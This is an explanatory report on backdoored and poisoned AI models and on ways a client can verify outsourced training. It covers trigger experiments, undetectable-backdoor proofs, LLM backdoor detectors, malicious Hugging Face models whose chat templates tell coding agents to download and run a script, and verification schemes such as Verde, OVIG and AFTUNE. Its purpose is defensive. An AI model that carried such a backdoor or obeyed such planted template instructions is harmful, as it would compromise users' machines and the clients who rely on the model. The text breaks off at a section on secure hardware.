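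Suppose the company orders 10,000 training steps for $50,000. A lazy provider stops after 8,000, saves about $10,000 and writes a false log showing all 10,000. Late steps usually improve a model only a little, so the model might answer 89.5% of test questions correctly instead of 90%. A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of nearly two points, too large to reveal that difference, and the company would need about 14,000 questions to reduce it to half a point. The company also doesn't know what a fully trained model would have scored.

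Like the customer in the BadNets paper, the company could set a target accuracy and reject any model that falls short. A lazy provider would then stop training as soon as the model reached the target. The company would have overpaid, and it could discover the missing steps only by checking the training itself. But the model would still be as good on ordinary questions as the test indicated.

A malicious provider wants the company to accept the model, so it has no reason to skip training steps. It trains the model well and adds a backdoor.

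### Stop signs with stickers

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on language model backdoors, credits Geigel with hiding the first Trojan in a neural network in 2013. In 2017, Gu and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that a training provider could do this to a customer's model. In the traffic-sign experiment mentioned earlier, they acted as the dishonest provider and trained a network on 8,612 images to find American traffic signs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Each backdoored version had a different trigger, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

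| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

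Another version gave a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square. Its accuracy was 86.4% on ordinary signs and 1.3% on signs with the square. The honestly trained model still classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, so the square had little effect without the backdoor.

The model with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest model. The low figure is a possible clue that doesn't show up in the averages. A client who tested each type of sign separately might notice it, but would have no honest model to compare it with.

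To test whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts the model to a new task, the researchers retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs from five classes. They left the earlier layers unchanged, as people often did when adapting image models. They also tried strengthening the backdoor before handing the model over.

| Starting model | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
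|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Strengthening it caused more errors on signs with the trigger but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, which might lead the user to choose another model. The test provides little evidence about what happens when a user retrains every layer, because the neurons that responded to the trigger were in a layer that nobody retrained.

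Gu and colleagues found those neurons by comparing the network's activity with and without the trigger. They suggested that a client could look for parts of a network that ordinary test inputs never activate. This might work on their models, but a more careful provider could try to leave no such parts in the network.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The change might affect only the last digits of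 the requested amount. The company could sell approvals to applicants.

To define "undetectable", let D be any test that the bank could run in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model)|

is negligible for every such D. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n measures the size of the problem.

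The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the bank can only query the model, so D can submit applications and see the decisions. In the white-box version, the bank has the weights, so D can examine them too.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the black-box case, a provider can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a digital signature made with the secret key. Customers who bought several inputs altered to trigger the backdoor couldn't work out how to alter another.

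Without the key, nobody could efficiently find an application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, even with the weights. However, someone who inspected the network might notice its signature checker, so this backdoor isn't white-box undetectable.

The white-box proofs cover only two simple types of network. Both have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. The other assumes that no efficient method can detect a certain faint pattern hidden in random numbers. If these assumptions hold, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data.

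In both white-box cases, the provider runs the right program on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified every calculation but let the provider choose those numbers could still accept a backdoored model.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A client who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that it had learned nothing. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training even without this conversion.

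### Backdoors hidden from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 work doesn't show how much the secret key helps its holder, and that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can do better than someone with it. They prove a result for deeper networks in which the key does give its holder an advantage.

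Their backdoor, unlike the bank's, lets the trainer change any input into a distant one that the network maps to almost the same output. A system that compares images by their outputs might treat two very different images as a match. The trainer can't choose an arbitrary output, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible.

The proof requires three conditions:

1. The first layer consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, turns many input numbers into fewer, and never changes during training.
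2. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so inputs that are far apart when they enter these layers stay fairly far apart, and close ones stay fairly close.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The second condition ensures that any unusually close pair of outputs comes from the first layer. This lets the researchers prove that nobody else can efficiently find such a pair, again assuming that lattice problems are hard.

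If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the difference in the definition above is at most about

√(m/n)

for every test D, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound holds even for a test with unlimited time, because the honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same probability distribution. For instance, if n is 10,000 and m is 100, the difference is about 0.1. Someone who received one of the two models at random could guess which it was with at most about 55% accuracy.

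To measure the trainer's advantage, the researchers divide the smallest distance between outputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve by the largest distance that the trainer gets with the key. This ratio is at least roughly

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With the same n and m, and a β of one billion, the trainer could bring two outputs about 10¹⁸ times closer together than anyone else could.

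Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers representing it, with similar lists for similar items. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with about 84% for the best purely linear models. When the researchers added the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot, the new embedding was much closer to the original one than another boot's embedding was.

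This shows that a useful network can contain the backdoor, but not that the backdoor would be undetectable at this size. The first layer turned 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which is far too large to guarantee secrecy. The formula for the trainer's advantage gives a value below 1, so it provides no guarantee either. The researchers left the actual statistical difference for future work.

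In separate tests of a single layer with 100 inputs, the secret pattern produced distances 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best of three search methods could find. But the proof of statistical secrecy doesn't cover backdoors this strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect them.

### How far the proofs apply to models in use

Few models in use meet all three conditions. A language model might meet the third because text is discrete. But training normally adjusts its first layer, and its later layers don't reliably preserve distances. Ordinary image classifiers don't meet all three either, because a classifier with ten classes reduces a picture to ten numbers, so many different pictures must get the same result. Bogdanov and colleagues tested embeddings partly for this reason.

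Other researchers have extended the theory to more realistic networks, with weaker guarantees. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers standard image classifiers and proves that no efficient test can find its backdoor, under an assumption similar to one from 2022. Three existing detectors failed to find it in nine combinations of network and dataset. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) builds backdoors in modern networks, but only conjectures that they are undetectable in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to language models, but it relies on cryptography that is far too slow to use and requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs.

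A provider has an advantage here over someone who can only supply data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels on training examples can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The defender may not be able to get those examples, however, because a rare trigger may never turn up. The proof doesn't cover a provider who alters the weights or the random numbers.

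Nobody has shown that a practical backdoor in an ordinary large language model would be undetectable, or that a client could rule one out.

### What detectors achieve on language models

Published detectors do well against some known attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, gives a detector called BAIT an average score of 0.98 for ranking backdoored models above clean ones, compared with 0.61 for older methods and 0.5 for guessing. About half of the models in the test had backdoors, and each backdoor made the model write a fixed sentence. A detector can search for a fixed sentence, but a veterinary model backdoored to recommend ten times the correct dose could word its answer in many ways.

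Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, samples text from a suspect model, which may reproduce some of the poisoned examples it memorised. The scanner then looks for strings that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered working triggers for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights.

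Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 models. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. Only about 8% of the models it flags would have a backdoor.

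The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data and reproducing it when sampled. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor is triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it, though a larger sample might have revealed more.

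Other methods look inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers found internal signals that identified triggered inputs almost perfectly, but they already knew the trigger. Some of the signals had no effect on the switch, so suppressing them wouldn't have removed the backdoor.

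Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that uses a fine-tuned model's weights to rank every token in the vocabulary, without running the model or knowing the trigger. One of the trigger's tokens often ranks first. But when Khilar tested an attacker who knew how the method worked, it identified the trigger in none of 16 models. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models for which the paper's summary gives a success rate.

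A company could instead screen the questions that people send to the finished model. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four scanners that do this on models that handle both text and images, and none detected the triggers reliably. One scanner, which looks for gibberish, caught 70% of triggers that used look-alike letters. The scanners caught almost none of the triggers that were ordinary words, which aren't suspicious by themselves.

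### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a client might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. To use the method, the client must know enough about the pattern of the correct answers to work out one answer from several others.

For example, suppose the correct dose of a drug is proportional to an animal's weight, and the provider has made the model give a false dose for a 12 kg dog. The company can split 12 kg at random into two parts, such as 5 and 7, ask the model for the dose for each, and add the answers. It repeats this with other random splits and takes the median of the sums. The provider can make the result wrong only by corrupting the answers for a large share of weights, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

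The researchers illustrate the same idea with a program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the client picks a random number u and asks the program for

(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calculations. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3 × 15% = 45%, so the final answer is right more than half the time. If the client repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls quickly.

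Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a client can use a model to produce answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not that model had a backdoor. The client doesn't need to see the weights or trust the model's maker. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers closely follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees.

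A simpler defence is to add random noise to an input several times and combine the model's answers. This can cancel a small malicious change if the client knows roughly how large it could be. But a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one, so the noisy versions produce the same wrong answer. Splitting the dog's weight at random avoids this because the client queries the model on weights from across the whole range.

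Companies cannot yet use these results to clean a chatbot. No known formula relates the correct answer to a question about a limping dog to the correct answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

For language models, researchers instead adjust the weights and measure whether the backdoor still works. *BackFlush* (2026) tested its method on triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. The triggers originally worked 95% to 99% of the time, and the best version of the method cut this to under 1% without making the model's ordinary text noticeably worse. This is promising for backdoors like these, but a client with an unknown backdoor couldn't measure whether the method had worked.

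### Models and malware from public repositories

Someone who downloads a pretrained model faces the same risk of a hidden backdoor, usually without a contract with whoever trained it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of image models. They found 22 entries with no hash. Another model's hash didn't match its file, probably because the author had forgotten to update the hash. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

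Opening a downloaded model can also run malicious code on the user's computer. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which allows a file to contain instructions that run when someone loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but they don't protect a user who runs other programs that come with the model.

In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and published a fake version on Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the instructions asked users to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats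 OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer, the security firm that identified the fake, believes the count was almost certainly inflated, so popularity on such a site is weak evidence that a model is safe.

A model's configuration file can be dangerous too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model from November 2026. If the user had allowed the model's own code to run, the malicious program ran before the computer read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and the security firm JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

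The same month, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Two had Windows spyware hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model doesn't read. The attacker later changed the chat template, the file's instructions for formatting a conversation, so that the model began its replies with a command that would unpack and start the spyware.

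The other three models targeted coding agents that can run commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the models' templates contained instructions for an agent to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, but this isn't a count of infected computers, despite the title of Düzgün's report. A Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), points out that chatting with one of the two models containing the spying program infected a computer only if the user also ran the command the model suggested.

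Düzgün has released a free tool that looks for hidden programs and suspicious templates without running the model. It can also make a clean copy of a model file, but the copy keeps the original weights, including any backdoor in them.

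## How can a client check that training was done as ordered?

Tests of a finished model can miss both skipped steps and backdoors, so a client may want to check the training itself. To do this, the client must specify in its order not just the code and the data, but also the starting weights, the sequence of the records, the settings and all the random numbers. Controlling only these last four is enough to plant some of the backdoors described earlier.

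Anyone with suitable machines can repeat the training and compare the results, but a client that had such machines wouldn't have needed to rent them. A client without them can repeat a small part of the training, pay a second provider to repeat all of it, or ask for a mathematical proof that the training was done as ordered.

### Saved checkpoints

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The provider saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records which examples it used between them. The client loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next and measures the distance between its own weights and the provider's. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the client repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest training normally changes them a little at a time.

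The client has to allow for some difference between results, because honest runs on different processors rarely match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add long sums in different orders, and the small differences build up over many training steps.

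A dishonest provider can hide changes within that allowance. Fang and colleagues demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning in 2023, and Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, later measured how much an attacker could achieve. Their attacker wanted to change a model's answers to 100 chosen inputs on which it only narrowly preferred the right answer. In place of the honest gradient, the attacker used

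G_honest + λ G_target

where G_target pushes the model towards the wrong answers. The attacker made λ as large as possible without failing the check. When the check compared the weights of Qwen3-4B after every step, the attack changed none of the answers. When it compared them every 400 steps, the attack changed 31%, and at 2,000 steps it changed all of them. With ResNet-152, an image classifier, the attack changed 60% of the answers even when the check compared every step.

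Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the records the provider claims to have just used. A model usually predicts a text better right after training on it, so the test can expose a provider that ignored the ordered data, but it is less suited to exposing one that used the ordered data and then added something. In a 100-step test on Qwen3-4B, Su and colleagues' attack changed 86% of the answers whether or not the client used this check. The attack still changed 64% when seven servers trained the same model and the client looked for one whose model behaved unlike the others. These tests reproduced only the rule each method uses to accept or reject a run, so the complete systems might do somewhat better.

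Ordinary accuracy tests showed almost no sign of the attack. In a longer run, the researchers changed ResNet-152's answers to all ten inputs they had targeted, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Two providers and a referee

Verde is a system for clients who can afford to pay two providers to each do the whole training job. The client accepts the result if the providers' final weights match. If the weights differ, the client can find out which provider is wrong without repeating the training.

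Suppose the veterinary company orders 10,000 training steps from two providers, and each saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. They return different models. The dispute then goes as follows:

1. Each provider sends the hashes of its 100 checkpoints. The hashes match up to step 6,300 and differ at step 6,400.
2. Both providers repeat those 100 steps, starting from the checkpoint at step 6,300, and send a hash after each one. The hashes match after step 6,341 and differ after step 6,342.
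3. A training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each provider lists the operations in step 6,342 in a fixed order, with hashes of what went into each operation and what came out. The company finds the first operation on which the lists disagree.
4. The company settles the disagreement over that one operation.

If the providers name different operations, the company can look up the right one in its own order. If they disagree about an input, the company traces it to its source, which is the training data, the last checkpoint they agreed on, or an earlier operation they agreed on. If they disagree only about the output, the company gets the inputs from them and runs the operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A provider can't change its list of operations partway through, because the hash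 it sends for step 6,342 already covers that list.

If each provider saves N checkpoints in every round, it has to repeat at most this share of the training:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With 100 checkpoints, that is about 1%. For a model with 8 billion weights, 100 copies of the weights take up about three terabytes. Adam, a common training method, also keeps running averages that together are twice the size of the weights, so complete checkpoints would need about three times as much space.

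The client gets the right model if at least one provider is honest, even if the other altered only one step in 10,000. A majority vote would need most providers to be honest. But if both providers are dishonest and return the same altered model, no dispute starts. If they return different altered models, the client exposes one provider and accepts the other's model. Arun and colleagues warn that supposedly separate providers may rent from the same data centre, where one intruder could corrupt both.

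Honest providers must also get the same result down to the last bit, or harmless rounding differences would start disputes. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes every processor do its additions in the same order. When two matrices are multiplied, each entry in the product is a long sum. RepOps lets a processor work on many entries at once, but it adds the terms of each sum one after another.

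This slows training. For a Llama model with about one billion weights, training took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. At the 67% slowdown, a client using two providers would pay for about 3.3 ordinary runs (2 × 1.67).

The overhead in practice is probably higher, because RepOps currently supports only 32-bit arithmetic and the researchers compared it with ordinary 32-bit training, whereas developers commonly use 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. RepOps also guarantees matching results only when each provider uses a single graphics processor, so it can't yet handle models that need many. Arun and colleagues cite another method, which calculates in higher precision and records how it rounded certain results. This method slowed training by only 20% to 40% but produced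 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

Independent measurements would be useful, because the people who built Verde have a commercial interest in it. Eight of the nine researchers list an affiliation with Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised machine learning. The ninth lists a university and a16z crypto, an investment firm.

Providers may also object to the client being the judge, since a client could avoid paying by calling honest work false. Arun and colleagues hope that a program on a blockchain could judge instead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* considers Verde poorly suited to this because the judge has to hold the whole program and multiply large tables.

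### Replaying random intervals

A client who doesn't want to pay for two complete training runs can pay for one and have someone repeat randomly chosen parts of it. Su and colleagues' system, OVIG, improves on proof-of-learning in how it chooses the sample and how it compares the results.

The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps, and publishes a commitment to all the saved states and the final model. After that, a public source of random numbers selects the intervals to check. The provider can't know in advance which intervals will be checked, and can't change the saved states or the final model once it finds out. Each interval starts from the state saved at the end of the previous one, so the provider can't substitute different weights between them.

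A committee repeats each selected training interval. Each member computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one using the weights from the member's own replay and one using the provider's weights. The members compare the gradients number by number and check that the small, medium and large differences all stay within set limits. A change that affects only a few numbers might barely alter the total distance between the gradients, but it would still show up among the largest differences.

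Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on ten kinds of graphics processor and tripling the differences they observed. When they reused limits for different data, text lengths and processors, the worst failure rate for honest intervals was 1.1%.

OVIG rejected every altered interval that the researchers checked. In some of these intervals, the provider had used only nine tenths of a batch or changed a single input token. The attacker with 100 chosen inputs changed none of the answers, even with 2,000-step intervals. But none of these attacks was a backdoor with a trigger, and the researchers exclude attacks on the running averages that some training methods keep alongside the weights.

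The OVIG paper estimates the extra computation and storage needed for a million steps of fine-tuning one part of Qwen3-4B, with 2,000-step intervals and a committee of five. Checking 5% of the intervals would add 14.3% to the computation, and checking 10% would add 28.4%. The saved states would take up 46 gigabytes, whereas saving every step would take about 91 terabytes. OVIG needs an honest majority on the committee, and the committee must have the training data, so it wouldn't suit a company with confidential case records.

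### Checking a model the client never receives

Companies that fine-tune a commercial model through its maker's service often never get the weights, so neither they nor a committee can repeat any of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE for this situation. It repeats parts of the training inside secure hardware on the provider's side, which can prove to the client which program it is running.

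The provider trains on ordinary processors and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks, and the secure hardware recalculates them and reports whether the results match the saved numbers within a small tolerance. The secure hardware has too little memory for a large model, but it can hold one block.

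In tests on models with 8 and 14 billion weights, keeping these records made training 11% to 36% slower. The provider had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, the veterinary company's 20,000 answers would require 1.3 to 3 terabytes.

Checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes, so checking all of them would be slow. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the smaller model trained in 76 seconds, and each block took 48 seconds to check. If each step used 16 examples, which fits the paper's other calculations, there would be about 128 blocks. Checking them all would take about 1.7 hours on one secure processor, though a client could use several processors at once.

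Here too, an attacker could try to hide changes within the tolerance allowed for rounding errors. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor required changes to the weights far larger than the rounding errors in training. For checking a model's answers instead of its training, they recommend at least 32 bits, because the common 16-bit format was too imprecise to distinguish some attacks from rounding errors.

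### What a sample misses

Random checks work well against a provider that fakes a large share of the training to save effort. If a run has 500 intervals, the provider fakes the last fifth, and the client checks 25 intervals at random, the chance of missing all the fakes is about 0.4%.

A malicious provider can confine its tampering to a small part of the run. Souly and colleagues needed only four batches of purely poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. Whoever runs the training can arrange such batches, unlike an outsider who posts text on the web. Those four steps would fit into a single 2,000-step interval, and the provider could put them near the end so that later training didn't weaken the backdoor.

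A client who checks 5% of the intervals would then miss the backdoor 95% of the time. The client would have to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching it.

AFTUNE has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks gives an 87% chance of catching a provider who skips a quarter of the steps. But if the provider alters weights in only one block, the client has to check half of the blocks to have a 50% chance of catching the change.

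They suggest choosing blocks according to the attack the client fears most. Poisoned records have to enter through the first layers, so the client can concentrate on the blocks there. In one example, with a tenth of the records poisoned, this raised the chance of detection from 36% to 98% while halving the number of blocks checked. The client in this example seems to check 10% of all the blocks, which would be about four fifths of the blocks that receive the data. It would still miss a provider who edited the weights in later layers.

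OVIG also tries to deter cheating by making the provider pay a deposit, which it can lose if a check fails. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat and η the chance of wrongly failing an honest provider. R is the payment for the job, L the penalty, S what the provider saves by cheating, and V what it gains if the client accepts the altered model. Cheating doesn't pay if

(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

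For the lazy provider who saves $10,000 on a $50,000 job, p is close to 1 and V is zero, so losing the payment is enough to deter it. If a backdoor in one interval is instead worth $1 million to the provider and saves it nothing, and p is 5% and η is 0.5%, the penalty would have to exceed $21 million. No provider would risk that for a $50,000 job. The formula also assumes that the provider cares about money, which a hostile government might not.

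### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a client that the provider followed the order, without revealing the weights or any private data. The provider commits to the data and the weights, writes each training step as a long list of equations, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. If the proof covers every step, the provider can't alter any of them without being caught. The client doesn't have to trust a second provider, a committee or a hardware maker. Such a proof could also fill the gap in provenance records described earlier, because a customer could verify that certain data produced certain weights.

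Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main techniques. One of them, called sumcheck, lets a client check an enormous sum without adding it up, which is useful because multiplying tables of numbers consists of such sums. Suppose the provider claims that

f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1) = v

where f is a polynomial that the provider has committed to. The check has three steps:

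1. The provider sends a polynomial g(x), which should equal f(x,0) + f(x,1). The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = v.
2. The client picks a random number r, and the provider sends h(y), which should equal f(r,y). The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = g(r).
3. The client picks another random number s and checks that h(s) = f(r,s). The commitment prevents the provider from lying about f(r,s).

If v is false, the provider must send a false g to pass step 1. Two different polynomials of low degree are equal at only a few points, so the false g almost certainly gives the wrong value at r. The provider then has to send a false h, and step 3 almost certainly exposes it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

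Producing a proof is very slow, though checking one is quick. Machine learning processors are built for short, approximate numbers, but these proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that are often 256 bits long. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, this took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fitted on one processor only because the software handled one layer at a time.

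*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for VGG-11, a small image classifier. More recent systems can handle language models by supporting only LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains small additional tables of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take one processor two to four weeks, while the training itself takes less than an hour.

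*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports lower times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, and its software checked the final proof on a laptop in under 0.2 seconds. But the comparison may not be fair, because Xia and colleagues' survey lists the paper's model size as not reported.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving the finished model's test score instead of its training. The provider commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the provider proves how well the model scores on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training took. This stops a provider from lying about the score or adjusting the model to suit the test. It doesn't show how the provider trained the model, so a backdoored model could pass unless the test happened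 to include the trigger.

The table orders the methods roughly from weakest guarantee to strongest.

| Method | What the client relies on | If the provider tampers with a single step | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Models remember recent records | Probably missed | Saved checkpoints and tests on them |
| Proof-of-learning | Honest runs end close together | Caught only if the client repeats that step and the change is large | Saved checkpoints and some repeated steps |
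| OVIG | An honest majority on the committee | Caught about 5% of the time if the committee checks 5% | 14% more computation |
| AFTUNE | Secure hardware | Caught if the client checks an affected block | Training 11–36% slower, plus the checks |
| Verde | One honest provider | Caught | About 3.3 ordinary runs for a model with one billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Cryptographic assumptions | Caught | About 1,000 times the training time |

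For the veterinary company, Verde is the most realistic protection against a malicious provider, as long as the company's model fits on one processor and it can find two unconnected providers. If the company is worried only about providers who cut corners, checking a random sample of the work costs much less.

### Training on volunteers' machines

Some projects accept help from people they know nothing about. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, partly on machines that outside contributors offered. It used reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating practice answers. The contributors' machines generated these answers, and the project checked them before using them to adjust the weights.

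A contributor could save money by using a smaller model. The project used a check called TOPLOC to catch this. The contributor's machine sends a short fingerprint of the numbers inside the network as it writes text. The checker runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is faster than writing the text because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write one token at a time.

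Xia and colleagues say that fingerprints of this kind take little computation but offer statistical guarantees, not cryptographic ones. A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A contributor could write an answer by hand and then run it through the model. The project can make this harder by also checking whether the model was likely to choose those words. A contributor could also generate many answers honestly and send only those that push training in a certain direction.

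It is unclear whether decentralised training projects save money. *Crypto x AI* finds that the industry has mostly tried to show that such training is possible, and calls for more rigorous cost comparisons with ordinary data centres.

### Honest training on poisoned data

A provider who trains exactly as ordered will also train on any poisoned records in the client's data. If 250 of the veterinary company's ten million pages carry a backdoor, an honest provider may well deliver a model that has learned it. A second honest provider would deliver an identical model, so Verde would have no dispute to resolve. Every interval in a random sample would pass, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid.

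Verified training can still help the company find the cause if it later discovers the backdoor. With a proof covering every step, the company can rule out tampering during the run and look for the fault in the data, the code or the pretrained model used as the starting point.

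## Does secure hardware remove the need to trust the machine's owner?

Repeating a training run, or proving mathematically that it was done correctly, can take more computation than the training itself. Checking with secure hardware may take less. AFTUNE already uses such hardware to recalculate small blocks of a run, and on newer machines a client can run the whole job inside it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is a protected part of a processor and its memory. On an ordinary rented server, the owner's software can read and change anything. A TEE encrypts the client's data in memory with keys that the owner's software never gets. It also hashes the client's software as it loads and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a secret key. The signed measurement is called an attestation, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip's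 maker. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### From the processor to the client

Suppose the veterinary company rents a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. The company prepares a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, that contains its training program and the hashes of its data. Nvidia publishes few details of the card's part in attestation, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from public code, patents and intercepted messages. The attestation goes roughly as follows.

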